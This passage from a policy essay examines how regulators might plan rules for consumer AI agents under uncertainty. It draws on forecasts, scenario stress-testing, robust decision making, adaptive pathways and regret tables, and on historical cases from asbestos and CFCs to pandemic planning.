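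Sincere reports from users can mislead too. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence of whether agents save time now, but it is still a good reason to check users' impressions against measurements.

Finally, scanners drop topics they once thought important. The ICO made decentralised finance a main topic of Tech Horizons in 2022 but not in either later edition, while it has returned to quantum technologies repeatedly. There may have been good reasons for both decisions. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes third edition of its annual Tech Horizons report* notes that the 2025 edition also updated its coverage of some technologies from earlier reports, which partly addressed the problem. Requiring a written reason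 before anyone stops tracking a topic would be more reliable.

Whole teams can disappear as well. The UK government page for its *Horizon Scanning Programme team* now only says that the team no longer exists and directs readers elsewhere. If the organisation owns the log, a new team can at least keep tracking the old signals. As a further safeguard, Estonia's parliamentary Foresight Centre revisits its old studies after some years and compares them with what happened.

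### What forecasts add to scenarios

Forecasts can supply the rough probabilities and dates that the ICO's four futures lack. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that agents will make 2% of online card payments by the middle of 2028. If spending limits take 18 months to bring into force, a regulator that wants them in place by then has to decide by the end of 2026. The forecast helps officials work out when to decide, but they still have to judge whether a 30% chance is high enough to justify acting.

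Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to choose and organise scenarios. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a serious and plausible attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Among the available signals, they rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly robust, meaning consistent and independent, and predictions of specific dates and of economic impact as weak.

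Regulators would benefit most from conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. For example, a conditional forecast could estimate how many people would still use shopping agents if they had to approve every purchase. Sarma and colleagues think officials have neglected forecasts partly because ordinary ones don't show how a decision would change the outcome.

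Ordinary forecasts have become much cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. In a tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A regulator could now update dozens of forecasts every month at little cost. However, Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. These are the questions that matter most to officials, who should trust the bots less on them than on other questions.

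### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on standard tests. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved about 50%. They also expected the best model to answer 57% of exam questions from 57 subjects correctly, and it answered about 68% correctly. Forecasts made in 2022 for June 2023 came much closer.

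People who know the field well have also underestimated AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a prediction she made on 14 January about the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that the best agent could complete about half the time. In January the best agent could handle tasks of around five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, and in March, seven weeks after her prediction, she raised her year-end estimate to more than 100 hours.

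The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test contained few long tasks. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, which is hard to dismiss as noise. Cotra's revised estimate was also a forecast, and she doubted that METR could build enough new tasks to check it. Regulators can learn from this episode how quickly a careful forecast can go out of date. A regulator that scanned only once a year, in January, would have recorded 24 hours and kept that figure until the following January.

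The broadest recent comparison comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, who scored forecasts against 18 months of progress, including his own:

| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
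| Software tasks that agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

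Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well. This is awkward for a regulator, because the company leaders were the most accurate group but also had the strongest commercial reason to predict fast progress.

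Forecasts of AI may not always be too low. Todd's comparison covers one short period, and the errors aren't independent. Progress sped up after 2024, so anyone who expected it to return to the older trend would have been wrong about several tests at once. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

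The largest forecasting errors were underestimates of capability. Forecasts of use and revenue were also too low, but by less. A regulator using the ICO's grid of capability and adoption could therefore prepare for high capability well before the central forecast, but plan for adoption closer to the forecast. It should still allow for a sudden jump in adoption.

Todd also admits to misreading small numbers. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Officials could easily make the same mistake about adoption, for instance by dismissing a rise in agents' share of card payments from 0.25% to 0.5%.

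## Choosing rules that work across scenarios

A regulator who has scenarios and forecasts still has to choose a rule. Under deep uncertainty, officials can't simply pick the rule with the lowest expected cost, but they can look for a robust one, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. The methods for finding a robust rule differ mainly in how much work they take and whether the plan can change later.

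### Testing one rule in each scenario

The easiest method is to imagine a draft rule in force in each scenario. The Government Office for Science calls this stress-testing and suggests that policy teams ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" Officials write down what the rule should achieve, note where it falls short in each scenario, and amend it.

Suppose a draft rule requires a person to approve every purchase that an agent makes, so that customers don't pay for things they never wanted. In the ICO's four futures, officials might expect the following:

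- If agents are weak and rare, the rule works and costs little, since most users would check anyway.
- If weak agents are everywhere, the rule catches many mistakes at first, but a customer who gets 20 requests a day will probably start approving them without reading.
- If agents are capable but rare, the rule may help to keep them rare, because approving everything removes much of the benefit of having an agent.
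- If capable agents are everywhere, customers spend a lot of time on approvals and gain little, because the agents seldom buy the wrong thing.

Officials might therefore require approval only above a sum that the customer sets, then run the amended rule through the same four futures.

A team can do all this in an afternoon without a model. However, the method covers only the futures that someone has written up, and a rule that works in four of them could fail in a fifth. Officials who like a rule may also find it easy to imagine it working, so it helps to have people who didn't write the rule look for ways it could fail.

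### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making to search for failures more systematically. In *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, analysts propose a strategy they expect to be robust, look for clusters of futures in which it does badly, and weigh the tradeoffs of protecting against them. They then repeat the process with the improved strategy.

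Analysts usually do this search with a computer model. They run it hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, without treating any single run as a prediction, and record whether the strategy met its aims each time. They then use statistics to find the few assumptions that best separate the successes from the failures. The result describes the conditions under which the strategy fails.

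Robalino and Lempert used an early version of the method to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. They ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs for 1,611 futures. All of these matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone did best if new technologies spread easily or climate damage was small. Taxes and subsidies together did better in most other futures, and where they did worse, the difference was small. Robalino and Lempert then used a computer search to look for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

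A regulator can do a crude version of this for agents with a spreadsheet. Suppose it plans to rely on existing law and a complaints team that can handle 10,000 mistaken purchases a month. If a million people each make ten purchases a month through agents, and every mistake leads to a complaint, the plan fails once more than 0.1% of purchases go wrong. With ten million users, it fails above 0.01%. The plan will therefore eventually fail if use keeps growing faster than error rates fall, however good the agents are by today's standards.

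This approach can help people who disagree about the future. A minister who expects slow uptake and a consumer group that expects rapid uptake can both accept that the complaints team would fail under those conditions. They can then discuss whether extra protection is worthwhile without first agreeing on a forecast.

The main weakness is the model, since a spreadsheet with the wrong variables can give precise results about the wrong failure. The complaints example leaves out customers who never notice a mistake, so the real failure could come earlier and not appear in the complaints data.

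### Adaptive pathways

A regulator can plan to replace one rule with another as conditions change. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to arrange actions in a sequence, so that a new one takes over when the old one is no longer good enough. The paper calls the conditions under which an action stops meeting its objectives a tipping point, and the time when those conditions arrive the action's sell-by date. The sell-by date depends on the scenario, and a rough estimate of it is enough.

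Planners first define success in numbers, then work out when current policy, and each other action they could take, would stop achieving it. They then draw a diagram like a metro map, with a line for each action and stations where the plan can switch lines. They use it to choose a preferred route and decide what to do now, what to prepare and what to monitor.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water. They defined success as no floods for 100 years and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. Small improvements to current policy would meet these targets until 2030 or 2040 at little cost. Raising the lake slightly, with the existing infrastructure, would meet them until the 2050s. Raising it a lot would meet them beyond 2100, but it was among the most expensive options and wouldn't be necessary before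 about 2080. The plan therefore started with cheap improvements and more efficient use of water. It also proposed restrictions on building outside the dikes, so that a later government could still raise the lake.

A regulator of AI agents might start with existing law and guidance, then add reporting duties, then compulsory spending limits, and finally require companies to get approval before releasing an agent. Existing law could reach its tipping point when complaints exceed the 10,000 a month that the regulator's team can handle. This might happen within months if agents spread quickly, or take many years if they stay weak and rare.

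The regulator could also prepare for rules it might need later, which is similar to keeping land clear beside the lake. For example, it could ask payment companies to label the transactions that agents make, and ask Parliament in advance for the power to set spending limits. Neither measure would restrict anyone's agent, but both would make those rules much quicker to introduce.

Haasnoot and colleagues point out that most actions don't take effect immediately, so officials have to choose them well before the sell-by date.

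There is fairly little evidence for the method. The IJsselmeer study was a simplified illustration that relied on expert judgement and earlier modelling. Newer model results suggested that current policy could last about 50 years, not 30. Dutch water managers can tolerate an error of 20 years, but an error of the same proportion could take up all the time a regulator has to prepare for agents. The method also needs clear numerical targets, which policymakers sometimes prefer to keep vague.

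Companies, unlike the sea, may respond to a rule as soon as they see it on the map, by redesigning their products to avoid it or lobbying against it. This makes sell-by dates for rules about agents less certain than those for dikes.

### Comparing options by regret

Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the future that arrives. Officials calculate it by taking an option's cost in one future and subtracting the lowest cost of any option in that future. They then find each option's largest regret across all the futures and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which they can do without estimating how likely each future is.

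The numbers in the following example are invented. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores are worse. They include harm to the public, the burden on firms, and benefits people miss because of a rule. Regret is in brackets after each score.

| Option | Low capability, low adoption | Low capability, high adoption | High capability, low adoption | Both high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
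| Existing law only | 1 (0) | 8 (4) | 4 (1) | 10 (6) | 6 |
| Approval before release, now | 6 (5) | 4 (0) | 5 (2) | 4 (0) | 5 |
| Reporting duties now, stronger rules at a trigger | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 3 (0) | 5 (1) | 1 |

Relying on existing law costs almost nothing if agents stay weak and rare. If they become both capable and common, it costs 10 where approval would have cost 4, a regret of 6. Approval protects people well when agents are widespread, but if they stay weak and rare, the regulator has built an expensive system to inspect products that few people wanted.

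The adaptive plan is easily the best choice overall because its cost is close to the lowest in every future, although it is the lowest in only one. Approval has the lowest cost in two, so officials would choose it if they only counted how often each option came first.

Officials could also compare the worst-case cost of each option, or give all four futures equal weight and compare the average costs. The adaptive plan does best on both measures, with a worst-case cost of 5 and an average of 3.75. The measures can rank options differently in other cases, so officials would do well to try more than one before relying on the result.

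Regret tables have other weaknesses. An unlikely future can decide the result, because the method ignores how likely each future is. Adding an option can also change the result, even if nobody would choose that option, because regret is measured against the best score in each future. The scores are also only opinions, so asking a consumer group, a bank and a start-up to score the options separately would show officials which disagreements affect the choice.

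### What happens if the trigger works too late

The adaptive plan has a cost of 5 in the last future only because the stronger rules arrive in time. They might not arrive in time if the survey that should trigger them comes out a year late, the consultation overruns, or a company challenges the rules in court.

If the trigger works too late, the costs of the adaptive plan become 2, 7, 3 and 10. Nothing changes in the two low-adoption futures, where the stronger rules matter less. But when agents are both capable and common, the plan now costs as much as doing nothing beyond existing law:

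| Option | Largest regret if the trigger works in time | Largest regret if it works too late |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | 6 | 6 |
| Approval before release, now | 5 | 5 |
| Reporting duties now, stronger rules at a trigger | 1 | 6 |

Approval now has the smallest maximum regret and a lower average cost than the late plan (4.75 against 5.5). An adaptive plan depends on good timing, so a regulator that can't act quickly may do better with a blunt rule adopted early.

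If the four futures are equally likely, the adaptive plan has a lower average cost than approval as long as its trigger has at least a 43% chance of working in time. Officials only need to judge whether the chance is likely to be that high, and their own record should help. If a regulator's last few rules each took a year longer than planned, it should probably use the numbers for a late trigger.

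The example also somewhat favors approval because it assumes that approval works from the start. In practice, a regulator would need a new law, people who can test agents, and a way to deal with agents that companies offer from abroad, all of which could also be late.

### The case for waiting

The simplest argument for waiting is that regulators don't yet understand agents well enough to write good rules. UK Finance, a trade body representing about 300 banking and finance firms, makes this argument in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a response to the DRCF's call for views. It warns against "premature agentic AI guidance", so it objects even to advice on how existing law applies, and asks for discussions between regulators and industry instead.

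UK Finance points out that agentic AI has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to write a rule that covers the right products. Existing law mostly doesn't depend on the technology, and the FCA has made a similar argument about its own rulebook. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* gives the example of the Consumer Duty, which was not written for AI but could steer firms away from AI that discriminates against vulnerable customers.

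UK Finance's objection is less convincing on the questions its members find unclear. They don't know who is liable when a chain of agents makes a mistake, how much human oversight an autonomous system needs, or whether using an agent could count as "gross negligence" and so affect a fraud victim's right to a refund. UK Finance says this kind of uncertainty can discourage investment. It would be odd for regulators to settle these questions privately with large banks and not publish the answers, since small firms and customers need them too. UK Finance's objection is stronger against detailed new rules than against short guidance that a regulator can revise.

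Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general reason for patience. They argue that powerful technologies change society slowly, even when they improve fast. A review in the law journal Jotwell explains the stages they have in mind. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". If so, regulators will have time to watch and respond.

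In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, advocates policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience against catastrophic risks, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, gives the early internet as an example. When worms began to spread through networks and cause billions of dollars in damage, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at installing fixes, rather than restricting access to computers. These defences worked wherever an attack came from.

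They contrast this with the US government's attempt to control encryption. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications, so the government restricted exports and proposed that all encryption software include a backdoor for the government. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the early restrictions had lasted, they could have prevented much of this benefit. Requiring approval before AI models are released could also prevent benefits, and might not even stop dangerous models, because freely downloadable ones are only months behind the best.

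Relying on slow diffusion is risky for consumer agents, because many of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as changing how an organisation works, don't apply to a shopping agent that arrives in a phone update. They also accept that criminals don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They admit that the transition to the internet was rough, with 15-year-olds able to take down major websites, and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm. Resilience therefore has to be in place before the harm occurs, and they think governments have been poor at investing in it.

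### The case for acting early

The case for acting early is strongest when harm is hard to undo. A bank can refund a mistaken purchase, but nobody can make a customer's medical history private again after an agent has sent it to hundreds of companies. Regulators who wait for evidence of this kind of harm accept that some people will suffer it permanently.

Even when individual harms are small, waiting makes rules harder to introduce because existing systems become entrenched. If agents are required to keep a record of each purchase, a developer might need a few weeks to add this at the design stage. If regulators ask for it five years later, every company involved in those purchases may have to change its software.

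Regulators can rely less on good monitoring when rules take a long time to come into force. A regulator could notice a problem immediately and still have no rule in force for 18 months, during which use could grow eightfold, as in the card-payment example.

British MPs have made the case for acting sooner in finance. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025) page. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI* reports that the committee said a "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. More than 75% of UK financial firms were already using AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive practical guidance by the end of the year. It also asked the FCA and the Bank of England to test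 how firms would cope with a market shock driven by AI.

Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait-and-see" label. They replied that existing frameworks already apply and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. Enforcing existing law does count as action, but an adaptive plan needs more than a promise to keep matters under review. A regulator belongs in the third row of the regret table only if it has decided what would make it strengthen the rules. Without that decision, it belongs in the first row, even if it monitors AI closely.

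The committee had also criticised slow progress in designating "critical third parties", outside suppliers on which the financial system depends. The Treasury said it was still gathering evidence and expected designations in 2026. The delay is a warning that powers obtained early can still take a long time to use.

Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument for preparing early, which compares the consequences of preparing too late and too soon. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the damage could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, they will only have trained experts and built testing facilities sooner than necessary. But this argument works better for preparation than for restrictions. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile if the only alternative considered is a catastrophe.

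### Policies worth having in every future

Much of the disagreement about early action disappears when officials stop treating it as a single choice. Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from policies that make sense only on a particular timetable. For governments, the first group includes technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which depend on AI advancing soon, and waiting to see how jobs change, which depends on it taking longer. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

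A regulator of consumer agents could sort its own options in the same way:

| Policy | Worth having in every future? | What it assumes about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hire staff who can test agents | Yes | Nothing |
| Record which complaints involve agents | Yes | Nothing |
| Obtain the power to set spending limits | Probably | Nothing, if the power has safeguards |
| Publish short guidance on who is liable | Probably | Someone will revise it as agents change |
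| Make spending limits compulsory | No | Agents will spread before a later rule could take effect |
| Require approval before release | No | Capable agents will soon be common, or could do irreversible harm |
| Rely on existing law alone | No | Use will grow slowly enough for a later rule to catch up |

Waiting, in the last row, also depends on a forecast, and a regulator that chooses it should write that forecast down. This is easy to overlook because officials often treat waiting as the neutral choice and ask only those who want a new rule to justify their choice.

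The evidence needed also varies with the policy. Sarma and colleagues think that measures against dangerous capabilities should respond to what AI can do in tests, before companies release it, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Policies on jobs can respond to changes in the economy, although governments need to prepare the funding and training programmes years ahead. For agents, regulators can use complaints data to set rules on refunds, but they need to protect against many agents moving deposits at once before there is data on the harm, because the first clear evidence might be a bank run.

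## Whether past foresight led to timely rules

A regulator that acts before it has data on a harm is acting on a warning. Governments have received many warnings over the past century, some from scientists and some from foresight exercises they commissioned. The record gives a rough idea of how long governments take to turn a warning into a rule, and whether planning speeds this up.

### What "timely" can mean

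A rule might count as timely if it takes effect before the harm it is meant to prevent, before the technology becomes entrenched, or within a set time, such as five years, of the first credible warning. A rule can meet one of these standards and miss another. Britain's law on embryo research came six years after the report that recommended it, so it misses a five-year deadline, but scientists did not get close to the limit it set for another quarter of a century. Emergency rules in a pandemic can arrive within weeks of the first case and still be too late to protect thousands of people.

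Measuring the delay between a warning and a rule takes only two dates, but people can dispute both. Someone has warned about almost every technology, so the first date depends on which warnings were credible. The second is uncertain because a legislature can pass a rule that nobody enforces. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws together 14 case studies published in 2001, looked for the first credible scientific warning and then for effective action. The gap between them was usually years or decades, and sometimes more than a century.

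It is harder to work out what an earlier rule would have achieved. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, report an estimate from a study for Greenpeace on the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, soon after most experts had accepted that asbestos caused the cancer mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030 and saved 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders in expected costs. The estimate depends on how quickly builders would have switched to other materials.

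The UK Covid-19 Inquiry considered a much shorter delay. In November 2025 it cited modelling in which locking down one week earlier, on 16 March 2020, led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. A model with different assumptions about how people were already changing their behaviour could give a very different number.

Even when a rule arrives in time, foresight may have had little to do with it. Ministers may have been planning the rule anyway, or reacting to a scandal. Crediting a foresight exercise with preventing harm therefore requires judging both what would have happened without the rule and whether the rule would have existed without the exercise.

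### Five warnings and the rules that followed

Nobody in government had planned for the scientific or medical warnings about asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in fridges and spray cans. In the other three cases, governments set up a committee, a study or an exercise to look ahead.

| Case | First warning | First effective rule | Interval | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
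| Asbestos (UK) | 1898, a factory inspector's report | 1969, after barely enforced rules in 1931; full ban in 1999 | 71 years, or 101 to the ban | Studies of sick workers, then press and television |
| CFCs | 1974, a scientific paper | 1987, the Montreal Protocol, in force from 1989 | 13 years | The ozone hole, and the prospect of substitutes |
| Embryo research (UK) | 1984, the Warnock report | 1990, an Act of Parliament | 6 years | A specific limit, and a campaign by scientists and patients |
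| Computer trading (EU) | 2010, the "flash crash"; 2012, a UK Foresight report | 2018, when EU rules agreed in 2014 took effect | Nearly 8 years from the crash, 5 from the report | The crash, and a wider reform of financial law |
| Pandemic (UK) | 2016, an exercise about a coronavirus | 2020, emergency laws | 4 years | The arrival of the virus |

Some of these dates are debatable. Scientists had warned about pandemics long before 2016, for example, and the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans nine years before the Montreal Protocol.

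### Asbestos: a century of warnings

In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a man who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in his part of an asbestos factory. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that factories now took more trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers.

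According to Gee and Greenberg, experiments on rats in 1911 were later considered "reasonable grounds for suspicion" that asbestos was harmful. The Factory Department pressed for better ventilation, but in 1912 and 1917 it found too little evidence to go further. Insurers in the United States and Canada needed less proof, and by 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

Britain introduced its first asbestos dust rules in 1931, after a 1930 study of 363 workers found that a quarter had the lung disease asbestosis. Among those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, the figure was 66%. Inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under the rules by 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although insulation installers faced greater risks than the workers who made the insulation. New rules in 1969 set a dust limit without accounting for cancer.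 According to a later estimate, one in ten workers exposed at that limit would develop asbestosis.

The government sometimes acted because of publicity rather than better evidence. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos plant for a few months. The government responded by carrying out recommendations that an official inquiry had made three years earlier, and in 1984 it introduced licensing and lower dust limits.

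Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so evidence of harm always came from the dustier factories of the past. Companies could reply that conditions had since improved, and nobody could prove them wrong for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Something similar could happen much faster with AI agents. By the time a regulator has studied a year of agents' mistaken purchases, the developer may have replaced the model twice and can say that the new one is more reliable. That may be true, so the regulator needs a way to test the current version.

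Officials can also mistake a lack of research for a lack of harm. British vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Research to test this began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. As the European Environment Agency points out, the government kept citing an absence of evidence when nobody was looking for any. A regulator that doesn't record which complaints involve agents could make the same mistake.

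### CFCs: acting on a theory

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Until then CFCs had seemed unusually safe, since they don't burn and aren't toxic in ordinary use. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes the years before 1974 as a time of ignorance, meaning that people didn't know the harm was possible. A scenario workshop in 1960 would probably not have included an ozone hole.

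The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps at little cost. CFCs were harder to replace in fridges, foams and industrial cleaning, and these uses grew.

In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. They had not been looking for it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had shown that CFCs caused the hole. By then, large manufacturers had begun to support international limits. They expected to sell the substitutes and preferred one set of rules to many.

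The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to cut their use of CFCs by only about half by the end of the century, which was too little to protect the ozone layer. But like an adaptive pathway, it also required governments to review the limits against new science at least every four years. They agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992.

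Action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to United Nations Environment Programme figures cited in a presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). These estimates also depend on a model of what would have happened without that action, but the mechanism is well understood, so there is little doubt that the action reduced both diseases.

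Substitutes alone don't explain why governments moved much faster on CFCs than on asbestos. By the 1970s there were alternatives for most uses of asbestos, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. Gee and Greenberg say that asbestos cartels slowed the spread of these alternatives. Asbestos was also very cheap, because its price didn't include the cost of treating sick workers and cleaning up buildings. The companies that stood to lose from a ban on CFCs, by contrast, could also profit from selling the substitutes.

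### Embryo research: a limit set before anyone could reach it

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the consequences, including research on human embryos. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a criminal ban on keeping a research embryo alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At around that point the first sign of the future spine appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee set the limit as a number of days, which anyone could check, rather than tying it to a stage of development or the ability to feel pain.

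Parliament took six years to act, and the delay may have improved the result. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in its first big vote in the House of Commons, but ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which applied Warnock's main proposals without waiting for a law. Scientists and patients campaigned to explain the purposes of the research, including preventing inherited diseases. In 1990 MPs voted clearly to allow embryo research under licence, and the new statutory authority took over in 1991.

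In 2016 two teams reported growing human embryos for 12 or 13 days, the first time researchers had come close to the 14-day limit. The law was in place before the harm its supporters feared, and before laboratories and companies had built anything around longer experiments. It had also given researchers 26 years of fairly settled rules.

Warnock's 14-day rule is the clearest success among the five cases, but Warnock had some advantages that a regulator of AI agents lacks. Few laboratories could do the research, they depended on public money and reputation, and a single time limit addressed most of people's concerns. It is much harder to think of a comparable limit for an agent that shops, banks and answers email.

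Expert committees don't always have this much influence. In the late 1960s the UK's Swann Committee studied the routine use of antibiotics in farm animals and anticipated many of the later problems with resistant bacteria. Others then weakened its recommendations, mainly on the ground that the precise risk to people was still unknown. According to the European Environment Agency's review, nobody properly followed up the committee's concerns about resistance until the 1990s. Farmers were already using the drugs, so a restriction would have taken something away from them, whereas Warnock's limit ruled out only what nobody could yet do.

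### Computer trading: a study that met a law halfway

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. The UK's Government Office for Science was soon running a two-year Foresight project on computer trading, which had contributions from about 150 experts in more than 20 countries and reported in October 2012.

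The project found that computers had generally made trading cheaper and markets more efficient, but that programs could set off loops in which each sale prompted more sales. It supported circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, and common minimum price steps across exchanges. It found much less support for forcing traders to leave orders open for a minimum time, or for limiting how many orders they could place for each completed trade.

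The European Commission had already proposed new rules in October 2011, a year before the Foresight report came out. The law that the EU agreed in 2014 required circuit breakers and common price steps. It left out a minimum time for orders to stay open, although the European Parliament had backed one. It also limited the number of orders and required some firms to keep offering to buy and sell. The law matches the report's advice in some places and contradicts it in others. The matches are weak evidence that the report influenced the law, because exchanges and trading firms were lobbying for some of the same changes.

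The study came too late to affect whether the EU would legislate, but early enough to inform the debate over the details, which a study begun after the 2014 agreement could not have done.

Most of the delay came after the decision to act. The Commission proposed the rules 17 months after the crash, but they didn't apply until January 2018, more than six years later. That included a one-year postponement because regulators and firms had not finished building the necessary computer systems. With asbestos, by contrast, officials spent decades deciding whether there was a problem. Better scanning can shorten the time before a decision, but not the years it then takes to put rules into effect.

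### Pandemic planning: the right subject and the wrong disease

A pandemic was probably Britain's best-rehearsed emergency. Pandemic influenza had been among the most serious threats in the government's public risk register since its first edition in 2008. Officials had a national strategy, and in 2016 they ran exercises for both a coronavirus and influenza.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, nevertheless concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials wrote the 2011 strategy for influenza and assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with large numbers of sick and dead people. The strategy barely covered mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns. The 2017 risk register listed new infectious diseases separately, but with an estimate that one might cause up to 100 deaths, whereas Covid-19 killed more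 than 200,000 people in the UK.

This was partly a failure to use several scenarios. Officials had planned in detail for one bad future and treated a less familiar one as minor. The inquiry also blamed groupthink among advisers and a system with so many committees that responsibility was unclear.

The exercises had pointed to some of the gaps. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS and raised questions about protective equipment, contact tracing and quarantine. Exercise Cygnus, that October, simulated an outbreak of severe influenza and produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 officials had completed work on eight of them. Many of the people who were supposed to do the rest had been moved to preparations for leaving the EU without a deal.

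One part of this preparation was useful. After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the Act in March 2020, within a week of its introduction. The legal power for the lockdown itself came from a 1984 public health law. Ministers could therefore act quickly once they had decided to, but the draft bill couldn't help them decide sooner.

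The inquiry recommended holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, then publishing the findings and an action plan that sets deadlines and says who is responsible. Each lesson would then have an owner, as each signal does in a good scanning log.

### Are these cases chosen because harm followed?

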